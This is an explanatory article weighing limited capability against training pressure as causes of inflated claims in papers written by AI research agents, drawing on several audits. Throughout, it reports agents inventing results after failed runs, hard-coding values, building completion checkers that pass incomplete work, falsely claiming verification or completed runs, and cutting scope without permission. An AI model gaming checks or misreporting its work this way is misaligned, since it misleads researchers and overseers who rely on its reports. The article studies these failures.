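# Why papers written by AI agents overclaim: limited capability or optimization pressure

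## Two explanations for overclaiming in agent-written papers

An AI research agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out research with little or no human direction. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as a research agent if the system, rather than a person, chooses the next action within at least one stage of the work. In machine learning, where an experiment is software, some agents now carry out every stage and produce a manuscript in the format of a conference paper. Here, an agent-written paper is one whose experiments and text came mostly or wholly from such an agent.

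Many papers written by AI agents contain inflated claims, which make a result look better, or better supported, than the recorded work warrants. In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine agents each wrote fifteen papers in computational science, and 114 of the 135 papers failed an integrity check. One of the two main explanations is limited capability, meaning that the model loses track of its own work, designs weak experiments and fills the gaps with plausible text. The other is optimization pressure, meaning that training or search pushes towards whatever scores well on the measure in use. A model rewarded for output that passed a check may have learned to produce such output whether or not the work behind it was sound.

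### From idea to paper

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program, called a scaffold, gives it tools, instructions, a memory and a sequence of steps. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that produced 166 machine-learning papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. Work passes through four stages, and the agents in each stage save their output to a shared workspace for the next stage.

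In the first stage, agents read papers and public code, then draft a proposal around a single hypothesis and revise it until an automated reviewer accepts it. A planning agent turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, with the baselines (the existing methods that the new one will be compared with) before the main experiments. An experiment agent then writes the code, launches the runs and saves the results in a fixed place. In the writing stage, one agent works out which claims the saved results can support, and another drafts the paper and checks its numbers against the files. Other scaffolds write the paper in fewer steps. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, in which the model keeps notes after each experiment in the style of a lab journal, then uses its notes and plots to fill in a blank conference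 template section by section.

A claim can stop matching the record at any of these handovers. One agent that Lee and colleagues tested planned to evaluate four families of methods at two settings, but the launch script it wrote covered them at only one. The agent then built a completion checker from the script's list of runs, so the checker showed 41 of 41 runs complete even though four experiments in the original plan had never been scheduled.

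The agent's account of its own progress can also be unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that 641 of 849 failed runs in one scaffold ended with a message that the work was complete. When writing the paper, the agent also has to pick the right number from results files that may contain thousands. The underlying difficulty, according to Tang and colleagues, is that the same agent does the work and reports on it, which makes departures from the plan hard to detect afterwards. Checking the work is even harder for outsiders. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

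### Kinds of inflated claim

The crudest kind of overclaiming is fabrication, reporting a result that no run produced. *The AI Scientist* (2024) acknowledges that the first version of its system sometimes made up an entire table of ablations (experiments that remove one part of a method at a time) when it had not collected extra results. To address this, the developers instructed the system to include only results it had directly observed.

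In misattribution, the number is real but belongs to a different experiment, metric, model or run. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported a score of 0.1000 for one of its models. That value occurred 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting. Most misattributed results will therefore pass a check that only searches the files for the number. Failing to find the number doesn't prove fabrication either, because the agent may have computed it without saving it.

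Undisclosed substitution means replacing the required data, method or experiment with an easier one without saying so, such as training on a tenth of a dataset and reporting the result as if it came from the full dataset. Lee and colleagues saw agents cut experiments or switch to easier comparisons without permission. Such changes can be reasonable, but the claim is inflated if the paper doesn't mention them.

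The remaining kinds can occur even when every number in a paper is correct. A weak baseline is a comparison method that is outdated, badly implemented or less carefully tuned than the new one. For example, an agent might tune its own method for a day and run the older method once on default settings. Human authors also use weak baselines. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) found that 67.1% of the papers it analyzed contained at least one result significantly worse than what another paper had already recorded with the same method.

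Selection among runs means trying many runs or variants and reporting the best, so that luck is counted as improvement. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes a related case from a task that involved matching images with captions. One configuration scored 79.0% when searching from image to text but 0.1% from text to image. A second scored 79.26% from text to image but 0.1% from image to text. The agent reported the two high scores as the performance of a single method, although neither configuration achieved both.

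Finally, an agent can draw a conclusion that is broader than its data. For example, it might test one small model on one dataset, then present the result in the paper's abstract as a finding about language models in general.

### How the models are trained

Every model behind these agents starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Pretraining runs through an enormous collection of documents and adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Tokens are word fragments, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion of them. A model that predicts text well can continue almost any document plausibly. Given the first rows of a results table, it will supply the next row, with a score of about the right size. The training objective rewards a good fit with the surrounding text, whether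 or not the numbers came from an experiment.

Post-training covers everything after that. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates examples of good answers. A common next step is preference training, in which developers collect pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled, and train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. These stages turn a predictor of documents into an assistant that follows instructions and calls tools. They can already favor appearance over substance. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) note that training on human preferences can teach a model to rely on an authoritative tone or neat formatting, because raters tended to approve of them.

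In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, often many times, without an example answer to copy. A program checks the final result, such as whether code passes its tests or the answer to a math problem is correct, and training strengthens whatever behavior led to success. Nobody judges the steps, so a valid derivation and an invented one earn the same reward if they reach the same answer. If the model happens on a way to pass the check without doing what the check was meant to measure, training strengthens that too. Passing the check this way is called reward hacking, and it is called learned gaming when training taught the model to do it. A later section explains how the rewards come to favor misreporting.

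### The two explanations as counterfactuals

Both explanations predict inflated claims, so finding such claims in agents' papers is not evidence for one over the other. They make different predictions about what would happen if something about the model changed.

If limited capability causes overclaiming, the rate of inflated claims would fall towards zero as models became more skilled, even if the training reward stayed the same. If optimization pressure causes it, a model trained without that reward would inflate its claims less often than an equally skilled model trained with it. Both explanations can be true of the same model, because one concerns the effect of skill and the other the effect of reward.

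Suppose an agent is testing a new training method against an established baseline. The runs for the new method average 84.1% accuracy. An hour before the paper is due, the baseline run crashes without saving a score. The paper nevertheless includes a table listing the baseline at 81.3%.

On the capability account, the agent may never have noticed the crash. The error was one line in a long log, the plan listed a baseline, and the table had an empty cell when the agent began writing. The agent may have filled in 81.3 because baselines of this type usually score about that much. This would be confabulation, in which a model fills a gap with plausible but unsupported content without having learned from reward to mislead. Or the agent may have found 81.3 in the output of an early pilot run on less data and mistaken it for the final score, which would make the claim a misattribution. A more skilled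 agent would have noticed the crash and either restarted the run or reported that the comparison was missing.

According to the optimization explanation, the agent may have noticed the crash. During training, work that looked finished passed the check, work with an acknowledged gap failed, and the check never covered the logs. The model therefore learned to deliver work that looked complete. An equally skilled model without that training would have reported the failed baseline more often.

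Researchers have observed behavior close to this example. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) finds that agents still return a fluent answer in the expected form when their tools fail or their data are unavailable. It suggests two reasons. Training puts more weight on looking helpful and complete than on being grounded in verifiable information, and a tool failure reaches the model only as a short message with no instruction about what to do next. The first is a form of optimization pressure, while the second could mislead even a model trained without that pressure.

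A more skilled agent might have written code that did not crash, or fixed it within the hour, and its paper would then have reported a true baseline score. With no missing score to cover for, the agent would not have inflated its results, even if its habit of covering for missing results was as strong as before. A fair test of whether capability explains the overclaiming therefore has to give the stronger model a failure it cannot fix in time.

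Why an agent overclaims is also a separate question from whether it intends to deceive. *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from hallucination by whether the behavior is strategic, meaning that the system consistently uses false information to gain trust or influence decisions. A model can learn from rewards to fill empty cells without any such strategy. Knowledge is easier to test than strategy. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) uses a neutral question to confirm that an agent knows a fact, then checks whether the agent misstates it when given an incentive. A similar test here would ask the agent, outside the writing task, whether the baseline run finished. If it correctly answers that the run crashed, ignorance is a poor explanation of the 81.3, although the answer would not show how the agent came to fill empty cells.

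### What depends on the answer

If limited capability is the main cause, waiting for better models is part of the remedy. Yamada and colleagues expect that many current bottlenecks in implementation and debugging may soon disappear as models improve, though they allow that confident errors could persist. If optimization pressure is the main cause, waiting could make overclaiming worse, because a more capable model trained on the same rewards may get better at passing the check that determines them, including in ways readers cannot see.

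Better tooling is worth having in either case, and some evidence suggests it works. In two case studies of machine-learning research, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports five instances in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results. A coordinating agent explicitly told to double-check their work caught all five before the final draft. The agents also began with more marketable claims and dropped them in favor of negative results, so even current models don't inevitably overclaim. But tooling that catches a misread log may do less against a model that has learned to pass checks, and if developers use the tool's output as a training reward, it becomes one more check for the model to learn to pass. In that case the rewards have to change. For example, an honest report of a crashed baseline could score higher than a complete table with an invented entry.

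### Why the comparison is hard to make

The obvious experiment would compare two equally skilled research agents, one whose model has had outcome-based reinforcement learning and one whose model has not, but hardly any such pairs exist. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) reports that the major model families made reinforcement learning a default part of post-training after the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was released in early 2025. To study how reward hacking arises from scratch, Wu and Tang went back to two small models from late 2024.

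Audits of current agents provide limited evidence about why they overclaim. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same patterns of failure in all eight combinations of model and scaffold that they tested. They concluded that the models lack the ability to check what they produced against what they found. The shared failures are evidence against blaming one particular scaffold, but they don't show whether the models lack a skill or learned a habit, because all the models date from a period when reinforcement learning was already routine.

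Removing the reward also tends to remove skill. Ettinger and colleagues saw gains at each stage of post-training, including reinforcement learning, so an earlier version of a model is usually a weaker researcher. A base model is poorly suited to running a week of experiments. Even base models are no longer a clean baseline. The Olmo 3 team, for example, deliberately included instructions and step-by-step reasoning traces in the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training.

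Developers of some open models have released a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, after every training stage. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses such checkpoints to follow three base models from the OLMo and Apertus families. One of them also has a version trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. These models have seven or eight billion parameters, which is small compared with the models that write papers.

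The available pairs of larger models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which compares them, cautions that all of their post-training differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate a single variable. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) comes closer by comparing an early and a late checkpoint from reinforcement learning. The later checkpoint's willingness to lie depended much more on what it believed the grader would reward, but the tasks involved falsifying logs and breaking promises about code, not writing papers.

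## What audits of agent-written papers find

An audit of an agent-written paper compares the text with the code, logs and result files behind it. Since early 2025 auditors have audited about three hundred papers, and every collection they examined contained claims that these files contradict. The rate of such claims varies widely, partly because the agents differ and the auditors count different things.

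### Untidy papers and inflated ones

Many faults in agent-written papers are evidence of limited capability, not overclaiming. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the first version of the AI Scientist, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, on energy-saving recommender systems. They had to supply a working experiment for it to modify. Five of the twelve experiments it proposed failed because of coding errors. The manuscripts had missing figures, repeated sections and leftover template text such as "Conclusions Here", and half of them cited five works or fewer. Any reader can see these flaws, and they make a paper look worse.

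Several of the same manuscripts also contained made-up numerical results, which are inflated claims and much harder to spot. A count of "flawed papers" that mixes the two kinds of fault is a poor measure of overclaiming.

Newer agents look for the visible faults themselves. In one transcript that Lee and colleagues published with *Into the Unknown*, Claude Opus 4.8 searched its finished PDF for words such as "placeholder", "TBD" and "not computed", and found none. It had already declared the paper verified from end to end. More than 500 steps after declaring this, it noticed that a table listed 17 features while the text described 27. The omission was untidy and did not exaggerate the results, but the agent's claim to have verified the whole paper was false.

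Of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, 128 lacked adequate versions of the required files, such as a timestamped plan or a training log for each random seed. Lee and colleagues counted these gaps mainly as failures of completeness, which they treated separately from integrity.

### Invented results after failed runs

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the best-known early figure, that coding agents produce fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The figure is based on ten tasks carried out by one agent, Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. The full benchmark has 201 research tasks drawn from workshops at three major machine-learning conferences. The researchers used all 201 to test how well models generate ideas and proposals, then picked ten by hand for the experiments,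 most of them about trustworthy AI. The 95% confidence interval for eight out of ten runs from about 44% to 97%, and it doesn't account for the tasks being hand-picked.

Chen, Xiong and colleagues read the execution logs and found that fabrication often began with a runtime error or a missing software dependency. Instead of stopping or reporting the failure, the agent generated simulated results to fill the gap, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate. The researchers hypothesize that the agent prioritizes complete, error-free output and has learned to get around obstacles by producing plausible results. They did not test this optimization explanation, for example by comparing models with different training.

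In an appendix to the same paper, the researchers offer a possible explanation closer to limited capability. They compare their own scaffold, MLR-Agent, with a later version of the AI Scientist on ten tasks. Both systems faked results in more than half of the tasks, and just as often described methods that their code did not contain. The researchers suggest that the ideas may have been infeasible with the resources available, and that the agents had no way to find this out in advance.

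The logs show that the coding agent received the error message and then wrote the simulation, so it had not simply overlooked a crash. An oversight is still possible at the writing stage of MLR-Agent, where a separate call to a language model writes the paper from the coding agent's report, figures and log. If the report presented simulated numbers as findings, the writing model could have repeated them without detecting the problem.

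### Checking each number against the code

Hui Chen, first author on *MLR-Bench*, also led a larger and more detailed audit, *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). *FabScore* checked 6,978 claims from 144 papers. Each claim is a number in a table, a number in the text of the results section, or a figure.

The checker is a coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6. It lists the paper's claims, then searches the paper's repository for the code and logs that should support each one. If a paper reports a success rate of 85.5%, for example, the checker finds the evaluation script, checks whether it uses the data, model and metric the paper describes, and compares the number with any saved output. If that isn't enough to judge the claim, the checker runs the code.

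In one real paper, reading the code was enough to show that the script never measured the success rate. The paper defined this rate as the fraction of attempts that reached the goal within a step limit. The script instead set a base rate of 0.85 and added random noise, which gave the result a plausible margin of error.

Overall, the checker verified 50.0% of the claims and classed 21.2% as fabricated. It could not decide on the remaining 28.8% because the code was missing or there was too little evidence. Under its instructions, a missing log or data file does not count as fabrication in itself, which helps to prevent claims from being classed as fabricated just because a repository is untidy.

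Chen, Zhao and colleagues use "fabrication" for any conflict between a paper and its code, so the term covers much more than results that no run produced. Of the 1,479 claims they class as fabricated, 1,174 involve the experimental procedure, 206 the reported value and 99 the data. They used a language model to sort these by reason. In 44.6% of the procedural conflicts, a simulated or hard-coded value (one typed into the program instead of computed) had replaced part of the experiment. Another 24.0% came from formulas or metrics that the agent had implemented wrongly, and 3.5% from other bugs. These last two groups are mistakes, which can lower a score as easily as raise it, and they account for about 320 claims, over a fifth of the total.

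In most of the 206 conflicts over reported values, the paper contradicted the agent's own saved logs. One paper reported a difference of about 10 percentage points where the results file recorded 2.2. This group also includes misattributed numbers, because the checker is instructed to count a value from the wrong run or model as a fabricated result.

The researchers conjecture that agents hard-code values when a method is too complex for them to implement. This is plausible, but they examined finished repositories, which don't show whether an agent first tried to write the real version. Difficulty also could explain the hard-coding but not the failure to disclose it, since an agent that can't implement a metric can still say in the paper that it used a stand-in. In one repository, a comment said that the code created synthetic data "for demonstration", while the paper claimed a 15–30% improvement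 on real datasets. The agent either lost that information before writing the paper or left it out.

The rates differ widely between the five groups of papers in the audit. Three groups came from the automated systems AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS. The other two were accepted and rejected submissions to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author, to which people could also contribute.

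| Source | Papers | Claims | Verified | Unverifiable | Fabricated | Papers with at least one fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 30 | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 27 | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| AI Scientist | 30 | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent | 30 | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 27 | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |

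The accepted conference papers appear much more accurate than the rejected ones mainly because the checker could not assess most of their claims. Among claims with a definite verdict, 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected papers conflicted with the code. The overall figure of 21.2% depends heavily on a few papers, since a single hard-coded script can invalidate a whole table. Of the 1,479 fabricated claims, 1,027 come from 38 conference papers.

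The conference's AI reviewers raised concerns about only 13.8% of those 1,027 claims. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself. Only 4.1% of the reviews that caught a fabrication did so by comparing the text with the code. A reviewer that reads only the paper will therefore miss most of these claims, and a training reward based on such reviews would rarely penalize them.

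### Breaking rules stated in advance

In the audits so far, an agent might have failed because its own idea was unworkable or because nobody had told it what records to keep. *Into the Unknown* makes both explanations less likely. Scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, each proposed an unpublished follow-up to their own research and listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. The agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions. Some conditions were rules of conduct, such as a requirement that every number in the agent's paper trace to an entry in the logs. One task also required the agent to report every parameter value declared before the runs, including those with unfavorable results.

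The agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them up to five times so they could review and improve their work. Time pressure is therefore a poor explanation for the integrity problems in their papers. Among submissions by the same agent, longer runs were not associated with better integrity.

A judge model, GPT-6 Astra, assessed each submission four times. A condition counted as met only if at least three of the four assessments agreed, and a single unmet integrity condition failed the whole submission. Lee and colleagues sorted the problems in the 114 failing submissions into seven overlapping categories:

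- The paper and its code disagreed (90 submissions).
- Reported numbers contradicted the evidence (85).
- The paper claimed that the agent had completed work it had not done (68).
- The agent used held-out data, which it should have kept for the final test, during development (23).
- The paper drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21).
- The paper misreported baseline results (15).
- The paper presented hard-coded results as computed (2).

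The 68 false claims of completed work are the clearest cases of inflation. Using held-out data also makes a method look better than it is. The two largest categories are harder to interpret, because a number that contradicts the log may be too low or too high. The next section covers a re-analysis that helps with this by tracing individual numbers. Some integrity conditions also concern record-keeping. In one task, the plan had to be timestamped before the validation runs, so an accurate paper with a late plan would fail.

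Hard-coding was the most common reason for a procedural conflict in *FabScore*, but it appeared in only two of these 135 submissions. Newer models may hard-code less often. The task may also have given the agents less reason to, since they started from working code and a direction that an expert considered feasible.

The results for each agent show a sharp divide. The last three columns count submissions out of 15.

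| Agent's model | Passed integrity check (of 15) | Integrity conditions met | Paper and code disagree | Numbers contradict evidence | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 88.7% | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% | 15 | 12 | 9 |
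| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.7% | 13 | 13 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% | 12 | 14 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The gap between the two groups remained when Lee and colleagues lowered the pass mark to 90% of the integrity conditions. GPT-6 Astra then passed on 13 submissions and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on nine each, but the other six agents still passed on none. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, produced 12 of the 15 submissions with misreported baselines and both submissions with hard-coded results.

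No submission met all the conditions that the scientists had set for the research itself, not even the 21 that passed the integrity check. An agent can therefore report its work accurately and still not do everything the task required.

### How agents checked their own work

To see how the failures arose, Lee and colleagues also audited the transcripts of 64 submissions. Claude Opus 5 searched them for three behaviors the researchers had chosen in advance, and three of the researchers reviewed every finding. They immediately agreed on 156 of the 192 judgments and settled the other 36 by discussion.

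The most common behavior was lenient self-verification, which appeared in 58 transcripts. An agent does this when it treats a limited check as proof that it has met a broader requirement. The behavior appeared in all 52 transcripts from the six agents that never passed the integrity check and in six of the 12 from GPT-5.6 Sol. The cases listed in the audit include none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so they provide no evidence about how two of the three best agents worked.

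The resulting false claims can be small. In a task about choosing measurements efficiently, Claude Opus 4.8 counted its result files. The output showed one run of a simple grid baseline and ten runs of each of several other methods. The agent then recorded that every main method, including the grid, had ten runs. The false count made the work look more thorough than it was, but the grid method involves no randomness, so nine more runs would have produced the same result.

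In 21 transcripts, the agent reduced the scope of the work without permission. In one, Claude Opus 4.8 had to run its method on two hardware layouts for a quantum-computing task. For the two most demanding benchmarks, it replaced the runs on one layout with an argument that the results would be identical to some it already had. Its script for checking completeness listed eight required results but tested for only four. The agent disclosed the replacement in its closing message but also stated there, incorrectly, that no data were missing.

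The remaining behavior, insufficient backtracking, appeared in 34 transcripts. In these, the agent recognized that it had missed a requirement but wrote the paper anyway. This often isn't overclaiming. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its new method for modeling materials missed its efficiency target and performed worse on all three additional materials. It wrote the paper without producing the better method the scientist wanted, but it reported these shortfalls.

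Lenient self-verification is consistent with both explanations of overclaiming. The agent may not know how to write a stronger test, or training may have taught it to write tests that its work will pass. In the transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 declared its paper verified before rereading it in full in two late passes, when it reported nine substantive errors that its text searches had missed. This suggests that lack of skill was not always the obstacle, since the agent could find the errors when it looked properly. It also corrected problems once it found them, which is hard to reconcile with a simple tendency to hide mistakes.

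### Differences between judges and scaffolds

A transcript of an agent's messages and commands is uncertain evidence of why it acted, and a finished repository is weaker evidence still. The script that added noise to a success rate of 0.85 would look the same whether it was a placeholder the agent forgot to replace or a method it had learned for filling the table.

The rates depend on which agent does the audit. Chen, Zhao and colleagues ran their audit on the same 30 papers with two coding agents and asked human experts to review every fabrication the agents detected. The experts confirmed 142 of the 144 that Claude Code detected and 270 of the 337 that OpenAI's Codex detected. The researchers chose Claude Code because it raised few false alarms. But Codex found almost twice as many confirmed fabrications, which suggests that Claude Code misses many and that 21.2% is an underestimate. The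 researchers did not measure how many fabrications both agents missed.

Judges can also disagree about which system is better. In *MLR-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave papers by the later AI Scientist an average of 5.0 out of 10 for soundness and gave papers by MLR-Agent an average of 2.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed the order, giving the AI Scientist 2.4 and MLR-Agent 5.6. The averages that Chen, Xiong and colleagues report for the two systems do not show this disagreement.

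The same judge also does not always reach the same verdict. When Lee and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra assess 52 submissions four times each, its integrity decision was the same every time for 86.5% of them, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The automated grades agreed closely with the opinions of the scientists who had proposed the tasks on whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists were asked about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, not whether the numbers matched the logs, so the agreement only weakly supports the integrity verdicts. GPT-6 Astra was also both the judge and the highest-scoring agent, and a preference for its own way of documenting work could have widened its lead.

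Differences between scaffolds make it even harder to attribute the results to the models. In *Into the Unknown*, most models ran in their own developer's software, so each row of the table describes a model and a scaffold together. The comparison between The AI Scientist and MLR-Agent in *FabScore* is even less controlled. The AI Scientist used older models and had a much lower rate of fabricated claims, but it also started from fixed datasets and working code.

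Chen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that FARS had the lowest rate because it used more advanced models and a team of specialized agents, although they list its model as unknown. Other features that Tang and colleagues describe could also explain the low rate. FARS starts with the main machine-learning software already installed, so fewer experiments should fail during setup, and it accepts only ideas that fit a fixed computing budget. A separate agent reviews the plan for each experiment, and a program checks that the outputs are complete. FARS can also turn a negative result into a paper, so an agent doesn't need a successful experiment to finish its task.

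Those features could reduce overclaiming under either explanation. Fewer crashes leave fewer gaps in the results to fill, and accepting negative results weakens the incentive to invent positive ones. Despite the low rate of fabricated numbers, volunteers who wrote 282 reviews of 140 FARS papers still found integrity problems, narrow experiments and weak methods. *FabScore* would miss many of these because a number from a badly designed experiment can still match the code.

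## Confabulation: how models fill gaps in the record

Confabulation, in which a model fills a gap with whatever usually appears there, is the simplest version of the capability explanation. There is a mathematical argument for expecting this from language models, and papers written by agents contain many errors that look like confabulation. But many of these errors could come from a model that has learned not to check its work.

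### From an empty cell to a likely number

In the earlier example, the baseline crashes and the error message enters the model's context, which is the text the model can read as it predicts the next token. The context has a limited length, so as the agent launches more runs and opens more files, the scaffold drops the oldest text or replaces it with a summary. If the summary records only that the agent launched the baseline, the context no longer shows that the baseline crashed.

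When the agent starts writing, the model has to fill in the baseline's row. Its context contains the new method's score of 84.1% but no sign of the crash. In the papers it learned from, such a row almost always contains a number, usually a little below the new method's. The model therefore writes 81.3%, which is a much more probable continuation than "run failed". It could have opened the results file first, but predicting the next token doesn't require that.

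If missing information is the cause, supplying it should reduce the inventions. Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, describe something close to this test. Their system takes a published paper and its code, looks for an improvement and writes a new paper about it. During development, an AI reviewer sometimes criticized a draft for having too few ablations, and the writing agent often responded by inventing some.

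To stop the agent from inventing data, Miyai and colleagues told it not to and gave it structured summaries of the real results, with a description of each setting. The summaries were particularly important because without enough correct information about the experiments, the agent still tended to invent results even when told not to. Automatically converting the ablation results into finished tables also greatly reduced copying errors. The researchers give no counts for these effects, so these are developers' observations, not findings from a controlled comparison.

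The invented ablations also raised the paper's review score, because the reviewer could not see the result files. The writing agent was not trained on this score, but anyone who used the score to choose between drafts would have favored those with invented results. For one of the original papers, the draft the researchers selected scored 6, while drafts with more made-up numbers and claims scored 6.25 and 6.50.

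### Why a text predictor guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces some false statements even if every training document is accurate. They compare generating a statement with answering a yes-or-no question about whether a given statement is valid. A model that generated only valid statements could also answer the question, by checking how much probability it gives to the statement. If valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart, the model will therefore also generate invalid ones. The bound for a base model is:

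err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- V is the set of plausible statements that are valid, and |V| is how many there are.
- E is the set of plausible statements that are false, and |E| is how many there are.
- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model is false.
- err_iiv is the model's error rate on the yes-or-no test ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Half the test items are valid statements drawn from the training distribution, and half are false statements picked at random. The model's answer counts as "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|.
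- δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above that threshold and the total probability that the training distribution gives them.

Suppose a table has ten cells, each of which could plausibly hold any score from 80.0 to 89.9. Each cell has one correct score and 99 wrong ones, so |V| = 10 and |E| = 990. The model fills in a cell picked at random. It has learned eight of the scores but has learned nothing about the other two, so it spreads its probability for each of those two evenly over all 100 candidates.

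On the yes-or-no test, the model accepts the eight scores it has learned. It rejects the two correct scores it hasn't learned, because each has a probability of 0.001, just below the threshold of 1/990. It also rejects every wrong score. The model misclassifies a fifth of the valid items, which make up half the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The model and the training distribution both give the eight learned scores a total probability of 0.8, so δ is 0. The bound is 2 × 0.1 − 10/990 − 0, or about 0.19. The model's actual error rate is 0.198, because it guesses a fifth of the time and 99 out of 100 guesses are wrong.

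The model could avoid these errors by writing "not recorded" in the two cells. Because the training documents in this example always give a score, δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would no longer require any errors. But Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is above zero, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower the training loss, so pretraining tends to push δ towards zero.

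For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The score from last night's run appears in no training document, so the model can only get it from its context or a file.

The bound therefore makes confabulation likely when the agent doesn't look, but it does not show that agents must confabulate. Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered from a fixed database and otherwise wrote "I don't know" would make none. An earlier version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, fits research even less well. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that version counts a statement as a fact only if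 it belongs to the distribution of training documents, so an accurate report of a new experiment could count as a hallucination. The 2025 version avoids this problem because it allows any division between valid and false statements.

Kalai and colleagues also explain why models still guess after post-training. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with only a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, and guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a graded scale on which such an answer might still score below a response containing false statements.

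Their proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should say that it doesn't know.

This part of the argument describes optimization pressure, because the model learned to guess from tests that rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues prove what the best strategy is under such grading, but they do not train one model with credit for "I don't know" and another without it, so the size of the effect remains open.

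### Imitating published papers

Text prediction also tends to bias guesses in favor of the new method. Papers that introduce a machine-learning method mostly report that it beat the alternatives, partly because failed methods are harder to publish. A model trained on these papers learns this pattern along with the format. When it has to guess results, it will probably give a baseline a lower score than the new method and write that removing a component in an ablation made performance worse.

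A model can therefore lean towards favorable results without being rewarded for it. A later section covers a test of whether agents' errors favor the method they propose. This lean complicates the test, because limited capability and optimization pressure both predict some bias in that direction.

In one paper, about detecting images that belong to none of the known classes, Jr. AI Scientist reported that the results were averages over three random seeds and that the improvements were statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval for each dataset. Miyai and colleagues checked and found that the experiment had run only once. On one dataset, the new method scored 2.9 points higher than the baseline, and the agent invented an interval of 2.7 to 3.1. It had kept the measured difference and added the statistics that such a paper normally contains.

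Miyai and colleagues compared three finished papers with the code and results. Two described additional experiments that never took place, although the writing agent's instructions explicitly prohibited this. The invented experiments were in the secondary analyses, not the main results. This fits confabulation, since papers are expected to include such analyses whether or not the agent has run them. It also fits a model that has learned to invent experiments in the parts of a paper that readers rarely check.

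The third paper contained a different kind of error. It presented a "multi-scale" analysis as part of the method, but the code included this only as an option, and the experiment never used it. The agent had misread which parts of the code were active. Miyai and colleagues attribute such errors to code that is hard to follow because the coding agent makes many changes while trying to improve a method.

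The system's instructions may also have encouraged exaggeration. They required accurate reporting, including of negative results, but told the writing agent to leave out any limitations section. The prompt for generating feedback asked for ways to make claims more compelling "instead of flagging claims as overstated". Some of the overclaiming in these papers may therefore come from following instructions rather than from confabulation or a habit learned from reward.

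### Tracing 256 numbers

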